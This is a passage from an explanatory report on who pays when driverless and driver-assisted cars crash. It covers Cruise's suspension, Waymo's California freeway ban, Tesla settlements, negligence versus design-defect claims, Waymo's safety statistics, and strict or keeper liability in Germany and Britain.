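Losing permission to drive cost Cruise much more. Three weeks after the crash, California's DMV suspended its permits for driverless cars, and the company soon stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars. Its chief executive resigned. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024, according to Police1. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, and Cruise was already losing a lot of money, so the crash was probably not the only reason, but it very likely contributed.

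### Taking a whole fleet off the freeway

Waymo has faced injury suits too. In 2025 a cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, sued the company in San Francisco, saying that a passenger had opened the door of a stopped Waymo into her path and that she had been thrown into a second Waymo. She argued that the system for warning passengers about approaching cyclists had failed. A taxi driver might have told the passenger to wait, so the case raises the question of which duties besides driving a company takes on when it removes the driver.

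Regulators have affected Waymo far more than lawsuits have. In May 2026 several of its taxis drove into freeway construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides. Waymo's recall filing in June described more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The recall was a software update, which took about six weeks (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). The cars were back on freeways by the end of July.

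The update didn't solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymos drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. The order became public six days later, when KTVU reported it in *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

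According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the California DMV will lift its ban on Waymo's driverless freeway rides when the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing in the construction zones. It also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority, but kept operating on city streets.

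California's DMV left nearly 200 drivers without a recorded suspension after manslaughter convictions, but it took five days to act against Waymo over incidents in which nobody was reported hurt. The law partly explains the difference. A company needs the DMV's permission to run driverless cars, and new rules in April 2026 gave the department more oversight and enforcement powers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

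The difference is also reasonable, because suspending a driver's licence protects the public from one person, whereas Waymo's cars share software that an update had already failed to fix. The DMV did not have to wait for a death or prove to a jury that anyone was careless.

However, a suspension does not help people who have already been hurt, and its cost to the company depends on how much business it stops, which may have little to do with the harm. It can also make roads more dangerous if passengers switch to human drivers, since Waymo's figures suggest that human drivers crash more often. The DMV reduced that problem by leaving the city streets open, which it did not do for Cruise in 2023.

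### What the settlements hide

Most of these disputes ended privately, so it is hard to say how companies are usually treated. Tesla settled at least two more fatal cases in 2026. In one of them, a Tesla using its Full Self-Driving system hit and killed Johna Story, 71, who had got out of her car on an Arizona highway in 2023 to direct traffic around a crash. That system also requires a human to supervise it. The terms of the settlement are secret, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). Her death led to a federal investigation of how the system performs in sun glare, fog and dust. The investigation now covers 3.2 million cars.

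In September Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S had hit a fire engine in California. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading, and that a trial would have examined Elon Musk's statements about it. Carscoops assumes that Tesla wanted to avoid another verdict like the one in Miami, and it is probably right. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how much Tesla paid.

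A company can settle the cases it expects to lose, so the verdicts on record are a skewed sample. Tesla's two victories may understate its risk of losing before a jury. *Benavides* may make juries look harsher than they are, because a case that strong would normally have settled. Secret settlements also keep evidence about defects from other victims, and the table below shows only what became public.

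| Incident | Charged or fined | Paid the victims | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, San Francisco, 2017 | Nobody | GM, undisclosed | Nothing |
| Herzberg, Arizona, 2018 | Uber's operator, three years' probation | Uber, undisclosed | Uber's testing, for about nine months |
| Benavides and Angulo, Florida, 2019 | The driver, $1,000 plus $100 costs | The driver, undisclosed; Tesla, $243 million if the verdict survives appeal | Nothing |
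| Lopez and Nieves-Lopez, California, 2019 | The driver, two years' probation | The driver, about $23,000 in restitution | Nothing |
| Pedestrian dragged, San Francisco, 2023 | Cruise, about $2.1 million, over its reports | Cruise, reportedly $8–12 million | Cruise's driverless cars, nationwide |
| Story, Arizona, 2023 | No known charge against Tesla | Settled, undisclosed | Nothing |
| Mendoza Martinez, California, 2023 | No known charge against Tesla | Tesla, undisclosed | Nothing |
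| Construction zones, California, 2026 | Nobody | No injuries reported | Waymo's driverless freeway trips, by order in California and by choice elsewhere |

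## Is a self-driving car judged as a careless driver or as a defective product?

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* judged Autopilot as a product, by asking whether its design and warnings were good enough. Oscar Nilsson, in his complaint against General Motors, treated the car that hit him as a driver who had changed lanes carelessly. American courts have not settled which approach should apply to a car with nobody at the wheel. The choice affects what a victim has to prove, how much the proof costs, and which of the law's allowances for human drivers a company can claim.

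### One crash, two kinds of claim

Suppose a driverless taxi turns left at 15 miles an hour and kills a man crossing with the walk signal. Its log shows that he stepped off the kerb when the taxi was 66 feet, or three seconds, away. The sensors detected him at once, but the software classified him first as a cyclist and then as a pedestrian, discarded its prediction of his path when the label changed, and braked too late.

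A negligence claim depends on whether a reasonable driver would have stopped. At 15 miles an hour, a car covers 22 feet a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 33 feet before she brakes and about 11 feet more before she stops, so she would have had about 22 feet to spare. To show this, the man's family needs the log and an expert in crash reconstruction, but they don't need to know why the software failed. The taxi also broke the rule about yielding, which normally counts as negligence in itself.

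A product liability claim concerns the software's design, which every taxi in the fleet shares. Courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the risk-utility test, the family must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) quotes the American Law Institute's summary of product law, which limits liability to harm that is "reasonably preventable".

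The family's experts might propose software that keeps its prediction when a label changes. The company would reply that such software brakes for more false alarms, so other drivers would hit the taxis from behind more often. Suppose the change would prevent one death every two years across the fleet, a benefit of $5 million a year if each death is valued at $10 million. It would also cost $1 million a year to maintain and cause 200 more rear-end collisions a year. Honest experts could easily disagree about whether the average collision costs $15,000 or $25,000. At $15,000, the change costs $4 million a year in total and the existing design is defective. At $25,000, it costs $6 million and the family loses.

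Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Nobody expects a taxi to run over a man at a crosswalk, and the family does not have to propose another design. Asche (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that plaintiffs' lawyers have begun to make this argument about driverless cars. It may not always be available, because in 1994 California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases in which jurors know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. The company would argue that predicting a pedestrian's path is a technical matter, and the family would argue that every juror knows what a car should do when someone is crossing. If the family loses that argument in California, they can still use the state's version of the risk-utility test. Once they show that the design caused the death, the company has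 to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

| | Negligence | Risk-utility test | Consumer-expectations test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Would a reasonable driver have stopped? | Was there a reasonable alternative design? | Was the taxi as safe as people expect? |
| Main evidence | Crash log, video, traffic rules | Code, test records, fleet data, internal messages | Crash log, video, the company's advertising |
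| Experts | Crash reconstruction | Software, statistics, safety engineering | Few, if the judge allows the test |
| Cost of suing | Lowest | Highest | Low, plus a dispute over whether the test applies |
| Likely result | Family wins | Uncertain | Family probably wins |

Compensation would be about the same on either route, because it depends on the family's loss and not on the legal theory. A design claim gives the family a better chance of punitive damages, since the company's internal records may show that it knew about the flaw.

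The cost of suing matters most for smaller injuries. If the man had only broken his wrist, his claim might be worth $60,000, and a lawyer working for a third of that would earn $20,000. Experts who can analyze driving software would cost much more, so no sensible lawyer would bring the case as a design claim. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue for keeping a negligence claim, partly because they consider it the cheaper and more efficient way to settle ordinary crashes.

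Negligence law does not always favour the victim. Suppose instead that a man steps out between two parked vans, 30 feet ahead of a driverless taxi doing 25 miles an hour. A human driver would need about 85 feet to stop, so no reasonable driver could have avoided him, and a negligence claim would fail. But the taxi's laser sensors had detected his feet under the van a second earlier, when he was 67 feet away. A computer that reacts in a fifth of a second could have stopped in about 40 feet. The family's best claim is that the design was defective because the software ignored the sensor data.

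### Counting the software's mistakes as the company's

A company facing the negligence claim can argue that software is not a person, so it cannot be careless, and is not an employee whose carelessness the company must pay for. The family would then have to show that an engineer or manager was careless. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), negligence in a suit against a manufacturer concerns how the company worked, while strict liability concerns how the product performed. A team can follow every engineering standard and still produce a car that runs somebody over. A court or legislature that wants to judge the taxi as a driver therefore has to treat the software's driving as the company's own.

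In *The Reasonable Computer*, law professor Abbott (2018) argued that the law discourages automation even when it would save lives, because a human driver is liable only for carelessness while the supplier of a machine that does the same job faces strict liability. The paper proposed a negligence test instead for suppliers that prove their system is safer on average than a person. The court would judge what the computer did rather than how engineers designed it, and the supplier would still pay if the act was careless. Strict liability would return if, for example, the company had predicted one death every 200 million miles and the victim's lawyers showed one every 50 million.

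The negligence test would apply even where a generally safe system performs badly. Abbott imagines self-driving cars that are better than people at avoiding most collisions but more likely to hit white cars. A victim in a white car would still have to prove negligence, although that might be easy, since a human driver would probably have avoided the crash.

Abbott would eventually apply the machine's standard to people too. He describes a child who runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car doing 40 miles an hour. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 165 feet to stop, so today she would probably not be negligent. Under his standard, she would be liable if a self-driving car would have stopped in about 100 feet and she could practicably have used one. Motorists would in effect pay for almost every injury they cause. This is stricter than current law, and Abbott thinks it would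 be fair to victims, who do not care whether a person or a computer ran them over.

Casey mainly objects to this kind of proposal because he thinks the imbalance barely exists. He calls strict product liability a "zombie regime" because courts keep the name although most design claims already work much like negligence claims. If he is right, Abbott's reward would help companies little, and in some crashes it would hurt them. In the left-turn case, the company would lose its best argument, that no better design existed, and face a test it would almost certainly fail. It would gain in cases like that of the man between the vans, where the victim's family would bear the loss. Abbott accepts that victims would find it harder to recover damages, but expects most people to prefer a lower risk of injury to a better chance of compensation.

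In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), the law professor Widen and the automated-car safety engineer Koopman asked legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver" and make the manufacturer liable for its negligent driving. The company would not have to prove anything about its safety record first, and comparative fault would still apply. Their draft statute, published in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (2024), compares the software with an attentive and unimpaired human driver. It also sets a short period in which a person who has to take over from the computer cannot share the blame.

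Koopman and Widen describe a scenario they want to prevent, in which a car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, and the police arrest a passenger who was asleep in a reclining seat that the manufacturer provided for sleeping. They would hold the manufacturer responsible instead, and they want the same standards of negligent and reckless driving to apply to computers in both criminal and civil law.

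They also expect a computer driver to allow for other people's mistakes. In an example based on a real robotaxi crash, a self-driving car turns left at night across the path of a speeding driver because it predicts that he will turn too. He does not, and the car stops in his lane. The speeder may bear more than half the legal fault, but a sensible driver would have waited for him to pass.

The weakness of the reasonable-driver standard is that it excuses a self-driving car for failing to do what no human driver could do, as in the case of the man between the vans. Koopman and Widen partly meet this objection by keeping product liability as a second option, but that leaves the victim with the more expensive claim.

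A harder question is which human driver to compare the car with. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and the company stressed how hard the car had braked. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains that Waymo compares its system with a driver who is always attentive and never tired. Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver, who would also have considered whether to go so fast past a crowded school drop-off. A car could beat Waymo's benchmark by reacting sooner than any person and still fail Koopman's by approaching too quickly. Negligence law supports Koopman's standard, because courts consider a driver's speed as well as her reactions.

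### Letting the log prove the fault

Casey thinks none of these reforms is necessary, because courts can infer fault from what happened. He relies on a rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a pedestrian who could not explain why. The court let him win anyway, because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone was careless. Under a similar rule for products, a court may infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and nothing else fully explains it.

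Casey argues that driverless cars suit this rule because they record so much. The family in the left-turn case could rely on the log without having to find the faulty line of code. The same kind of inference has worked in lawsuits over Toyotas that accelerated without warning. Casey also counted 86 collisions in California between 2014 and September 2018 that involved cars driving themselves. He found that someone had allocated the blame in every one, nearly always to a human.

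This record is weaker evidence than it looks. The count relies on reports that California requires manufacturers to file, so the companies supplied much of the account. One of the collisions counted was Nilsson's, and GM settled with him even though the police had blamed him.

Access to the data is a more serious problem. Casey's approach works only if the victim can get the log, and the *Benavides* plaintiffs needed their own expert to recover crucial data. A court could respond by presuming fault whenever a company fails to produce its records, which would give companies a strong reason to keep them. Even a complete log shows only what happened, so someone still has to decide whether the car should have behaved differently. In a close case, that again requires choosing which driver, or which design, to compare it with.

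### Who counts as the driver

Several legislatures have decided who counts as the driver for traffic tickets, which is a narrower question than who pays the victim of a crash. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles*, the driving system is the driver when a court or police officer decides whether the car obeyed traffic law. Police can give the ticket to whoever filed the paperwork to put the car on the road.

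Texas used to treat the owner of the driving system as its operator for traffic law only. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) makes the system itself the operator, "including for purposes of assessing compliance" with traffic law. Citations go to the vehicle's owner or, for a commercial driverless service, to the company that holds the state's authorization. A victim could cite the word "including" to argue that the system also owes other people a driver's duty of care. But the law has no rule about who pays damages, so a company would argue that the legislature did not mean to change civil liability.

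Since May 28, 2026, companies have needed state authorization to run driverless commercial services in Texas. The state can suspend it, but only through a slow procedure, which the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles describes in *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The department must first find that the car's operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It then gives the company time to fix the problem before imposing any sanction. If the company requests a hearing and it isn't held by the legal deadline, the authorization is reinstated automatically. California barred Waymo from freeways, but Texas would probably have had to give the company a chance to correct the fault first.

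Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752* lists its required contents, including the alleged violation, time, place and licence plate. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, the notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it.

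The section that creates the notices sets no fine for them. They matter because the department reviews them, as *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* explains, and controls the company's permits. The department rarely used that power before 2026; a California State Assembly analysis found that it had taken only two actions against manufacturers since it began authorizing driverless cars. California has since added a direct penalty. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that companies will have to pay when their cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

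Michigan has gone further on compensation. Casey notes that its law requires automakers to assume liability for their driverless fleets, and insure them, when the driving system is at fault. A victim there knows whom to sue, but the law doesn't specify how a court should decide whether the system was at fault.

Congress has not decided this question. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which Representative Robert Latta introduced in February, would require manufacturers to submit safety cases, meaning structured evidence that a car is safe, and would override conflicting state bans. It passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 along party lines and was still before the full Energy and Commerce Committee in May 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*, the bill would not create new liability rules or protect companies that comply with it from lawsuits. The law firm also found that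 no legislature had adopted a "reasonable computer driver" standard for civil claims. A rival bill from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, the Stay in Your Lane Act, focuses on limiting where and how the cars operate.

### Britain's separate rules for companies

Britain has the most complete scheme. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for authorised vehicles. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This standard for approving vehicles is nearly the same as the English test for careless driving.

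The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) quotes a matching line from the Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road: "you are not responsible for how it drives". Users must still take over when the car properly signals them to, and they remain responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

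The Act does not make a company guilty of careless driving when its car kills somebody. The new company offences are for giving the regulator false safety information or withholding information the company should disclose, and the penalties rise if this leads to death or serious injury. Senior managers can be guilty too. These offences would have fitted Cruise, whose American fines were for how it reported a crash. For bad driving itself, the regulator can fine the company, order it to change the software or give redress to people it has harmed, and withdraw its authorisation.

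Most of the Act needs further regulations before it can take effect. In June 2025 the government brought forward small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026 and set full implementation for the second half of 2027.

### Which parts of the leniency would carry over

If courts judged the software as a driver, companies would inherit one real form of leniency, because they would not be liable for a crash that a reasonable driver could not have avoided. This rule would help companies more than it helps motorists, because self-driving cars can see and react in ways that people cannot. Companies would still be liable for lapses, since the standard does not excuse even a human driver who forgets a check. The experiments on blame also suggest that jurors would forgive a machine less readily than a person.

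Product liability does not give companies the leniency that the law shows human drivers, but it can create a different kind. Proving a design defect can require a software engineer, whom a victim with a small claim may be unable to afford. Human drivers have never escaped claims for that reason. If design claims became the only way to sue, companies would seldom pay for injuries like broken wrists, even when their cars were plainly at fault.

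Careless drivers often pay little because they can't afford what a court awards, but a robotaxi company usually can, whether it is sued for negligence or for a defective product. The award itself could still be small. In New York, the company would pay little for the death of a retired man under either claim.

Traffic statutes could extend the light penalties to companies. Texas and Arizona send the company the same sort of ticket that a motorist would get, and a fine of a few hundred dollars that hurts a driver is negligible for a company running a fleet. But a company's permission to operate is less secure than a motorist's licence, at least in California, where the state can take thousands of cars off the road at once.

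## Does it help a company that its system crashes less often than people do?

Strong evidence now shows that Waymo's driverless cars injure people much less often than human drivers do. The lower injury rate helps the company mainly because fewer people have a reason to sue. It is not a defence against those who do, because a jury in a design case compares the car with a safer version of the same car.

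### Waymo's record

The newest figures are Waymo's own, and cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. They had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 for human drivers. If the human figures are treated as exact, the 95% confidence intervals for these reductions are roughly 85–99% and 79–85%.

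The reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, largely because people still drive into the back of Waymos.

Waymo estimates human crash rates from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It raises the injury count because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to police, and it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Its researchers used the same approach in a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

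The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same areas (confidence interval 60–75%).

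| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's figures, to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| Reduction in San Francisco alone | 90% | 76% |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is two and a half times the IIHS's, but the two found almost equal overall reductions in crashes because the IIHS also left out Waymo's minor crashes. The choice of benchmark matters more in San Francisco, where Waymo's focuses on the streets its cars use and the IIHS's covers the whole urban area, including Oakland.

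Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a 2024 study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Claims reflect legal fault better than crashes do, because people seldom claim against a driver who did nothing wrong. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The injury figures are imprecise because Waymo had only two injury claims in the Swiss Re study.

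### What critics dispute

Waymo's cars drive on a different mix of roads from most people. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Researchers cannot correct for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. Both comparisons also leave out freeways, so they provide no evidence about the construction-zone failures behind Waymo's June 2026 recall.

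Many of Waymo's cars are empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the more serious crashes of several companies' driverless cars with similar human crashes. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that its crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole reduction, though some of the reduction in injuries must still come from them.

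The companies also write the crash reports. Jang looked at reports in which the company had named a police agency on the form, and found that at least 46% of the written accounts of those crashes never mentioned the police. Researchers who rely on these accounts could therefore miss crashes that belong in the comparison. But even if Teoh and colleagues had missed half of Waymo's crashes, its true rate would still be more than a third below the human rate.

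A harder dispute is which human drivers to compare the system with. The average for all drivers includes drunk and distracted ones, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Professional drivers would be a better comparison for a taxi company, but Waymo says no public data on them are good enough. Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans nevertheless estimated that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes objects that one incident accounts for a third of the statistical case. If the estimate rests on three crashes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

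Most of these figures count crashes regardless of fault, although fault largely decides who pays. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 driverless crashes and thought Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of them.

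### Are there enough miles to compare deaths?

Not yet. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 for every 100 million miles. If a fleet is exactly as dangerous as that, its chance of driving M miles without a death is

e^(−R × M), where R is the death rate per mile

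A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers has a 5% chance of covering about 275 million miles without a death. If a fleet does cover that distance without one, its operator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance and 400 years to cover the second.

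Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars by June 2026 and had almost covered the smaller distance. But people have died in crashes involving its cars, so it cannot use the test that requires no deaths. Counting every death regardless of fault also gives odd results, because it includes cases like one in Dallas in August 2026, when another car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

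In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 2.2 fatal crashes for every 100 million miles. (This is higher than the national death rate because it counts each vehicle in a crash and leaves out freeways.) At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. A fleet half as dangerous would be expected to have three, but could easily have none or six by chance. After a billion miles the expected numbers would be 22 and 11, which are much easier to tell apart. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman also says Waymo will have to drive a billion miles "before we know how fatalities turn out". Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to report deaths separately.

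### Why a better average is not a defence

Suppose a company's cars injure 20 people over a distance in which human drivers would have injured 100. One of the 20 sues, and her experts show that a cheap change to the software would have reduced the number to 19. Her claim depends on that one preventable injury, even though the company will want to talk about the 80 injuries its cars avoided.

Tray Gober, an injury lawyer in Austin, says in FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks* that jurors in a product case will decide whether there was "a safer alternative design for that vehicle" when the company made it, not whether it drove more safely than a person. Gober represents injured people, but he is describing the ordinary risk-utility test. If a low average crash rate were a complete defence, a company whose vehicles were far safer than human drivers could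 leave cheap repairs undone for years.

Negligence law treats people the same way. Even a very careful driver is liable for a single lapse, and courts usually will not let her use her clean record to show that she was careful that day.

The company can still use its fleet data in court to show that a design the victim's experts propose would cause more crashes than it prevented. Evidence that the company tracked and reduced its crashes should also make punitive damages less likely.

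The bigger benefit is having fewer claims. With 92% fewer injury claims, Waymo could pay 12 times as much for each one as human drivers' insurers do and still spend less per mile. But a family that loses $1 million and collects only a driver's $30,000 policy would collect 33 times as much from a company that paid in full. A company could therefore crash far less often than people and still pay more per mile for deaths, because it has to pay damages that drivers don't.

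### Geistfeld's proposal

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that a system's average safety should count for much more. One system drives every car in a fleet, so he would judge its design by how the whole fleet drives. A manufacturer would meet its design duty if testing before sale showed that the vehicle was at least twice as safe as conventional ones. Jurors could not then call the design defective just because a better program would have avoided one particular crash. Abbott's proposal also rewards a system that is safer on average, but it still lets the victim show that the computer drove carelessly.

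The manufacturer would still have to explain how to use the car safely and warn buyers that even a car in perfect working order will sometimes crash. Geistfeld thought it could give this warning by disclosing the car's risk-adjusted annual insurance premium. The manufacturer would also remain strictly liable for broken hardware and programming errors and, with some qualifications, for hacking. Geistfeld wanted federal regulators to adopt the testing and disclosure rules, which would displace most state lawsuits over testing and disclosure.

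The proposal would make liability much more predictable, and on city streets Waymo's injury record would pass the test easily. But a fleet can have a good average even if every car makes the same error. Miller (2026) reported one example in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, and Gober describes robotaxis in Austin driving past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, which a newly licensed driver knows not to do. A fleet could do this every school day and still be twice as safe overall. Geistfeld's exception for programming errors might not cover software that has never learned to recognize a closed ramp. Victims and companies would then argue in every case about whether the flaw was an error or a limitation, and the proposal would lose much of its predictability.

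Software updates are another difficulty, because a test before sale covers only the version tested. Waymo's published figures pool all its releases. Waymo (2026) counted just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet was covering about 4 million miles a week in the following three months. At that pace, it would take two or three weeks to show that a new version still caused less than half as many injury crashes as human drivers. Showing the same for serious injuries would take about seven weeks without one. Few companies have a fleet that large, and by then the public has already been sharing the road with the untested version. Simulation can help, but somebody has to check that the simulator is realistic.

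The objection that matters most to victims is that a safer fleet may injure people whom human drivers would not have injured. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, but some of the 7 victims might have been unharmed if a person had been driving. Geistfeld could answer that every pedestrian faces less danger, and that anyone choosing in advance would choose the safer fleet. That is a good reason to allow the fleet on the road but a poor reason to make the injured pedestrian bear the cost, when the company has the money and collected the fare. The warnings would not help her either, since she never bought the car or saw its insurance premium.

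### The comparison with drug trials

Geistfeld's test resembles the trials a new drug must pass. In December 2025, people on opposite sides of the driverless car debate used the comparison to drug trials. The security expert Bruce Schneier described both uses in *AI vs. Human Drivers* (Schneier on Security).

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, analysed Waymo's data on nearly 100 million miles of driving, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025). He pointed out that researchers end a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. More than 39,000 Americans had died on the roads in the previous year, and he saw "a public health imperative to quickly expand" the use of driverless cars.

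A computer scientist and a management consultant wrote *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, and one of them made the opposing argument. He wrote that a drug trial with so many deaths would surely have been stopped for a full investigation. He added that a company testing a cancer drug cannot avoid the rules by arguing that people would have died of cancer anyway.

Several of Schneier's readers pointed out that this is a mistake about how trials work. Patients often die in cancer trials, and monitors stop a trial if too many die compared with the group not getting the drug. The point about investigation is stronger, because a drug company has to report serious unexpected reactions however safe the drug is on average. American law also lets patients sue over an approved drug, usually over its warnings. Regulators could treat robotaxis similarly, using a fleet's average safety record to decide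 whether it may operate and leaving courts to decide what the company owes each victim.

Slotkin's comparison with a clinical trial has its own gaps. Patients agree to join a trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, and an independent board often monitors the results. Nobody asked pedestrians in Phoenix for their consent, and Waymo chooses where its cars drive. Slotkin's evidence also covers only one company. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but Teoh and colleagues found that its competitors release little or none, so outsiders can't calculate whether those companies' cars crash less often than people do.

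## When would a company have to pay without proof of fault?

Even if a fleet rarely crashes, the people it injures must still prove that a reasonable driver would have avoided them or that the car's design was defective. The family of the man who stepped out between two parked vans would fail to prove that a reasonable driver would have avoided him, and they would need expensive experts to prove a design defect. Under strict liability, they would only have to prove that the taxi hit him and how much they lost. A victim with a broken wrist would gain even more, because a lawyer could afford to take a $60,000 claim that didn't need a software expert.

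Under strict liability, the company would have to pay even if its engineers had done everything right and no car could have stopped in time. Based on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's review of 64 Waymo crashes, a company that paid for every crash would pay about six times as often as one that paid only when its car was, or might have been, the main contributor. The real difference would be smaller, because most strict liability rules reduce the payment to a victim who helped cause the crash.

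### Dynamite, faulty goods and cars

Some forms of strict liability would not apply to a robotaxi. American courts apply one form to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting rock. The activity must be uncommon, and driverless taxis still are, but Waymo's record suggests that they are less dangerous than ordinary driving, so a court would probably not apply the rule to them. In 1907 a Georgia court refused to class cars with wild animals, reasoning that people had more to fear from the ferocity of the drivers, and a victim's argument is weaker still when the car has no driver.

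Product liability is strict in a narrower sense, because the victim still has to prove a defect.

Under keeper liability, the person or company that runs a vehicle and bears its costs (its keeper) pays for the harm it does on the road, even if nobody was careless and the vehicle had no defect. A robotaxi's keeper is normally the fleet operator. The keeper of a privately owned car with automated driving is usually the owner, so the manufacturer pays only if somebody can bring a product claim against it.

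| | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Limit on payment for injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities, United States | Whoever carries on the activity | The activity caused the harm | Usually none |
| Defective products, European Union | The manufacturer, and sometimes others | A defect that caused the harm | None under the new directive |
| Keeper liability, Germany | The keeper, through an insurer | The vehicle's operation caused the harm | €10 million per event for automated driving |
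| Automated vehicles, Britain | The insurer | The car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident | None |

### Germany and Britain

Germany has made vehicle keepers liable without fault since 1909. The only general defence is force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event such as a natural disaster. According to the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), faults in a car's automation do not normally count, because they belong to the ordinary danger of running the vehicle. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, so they can be paid before anyone has worked out what went wrong.

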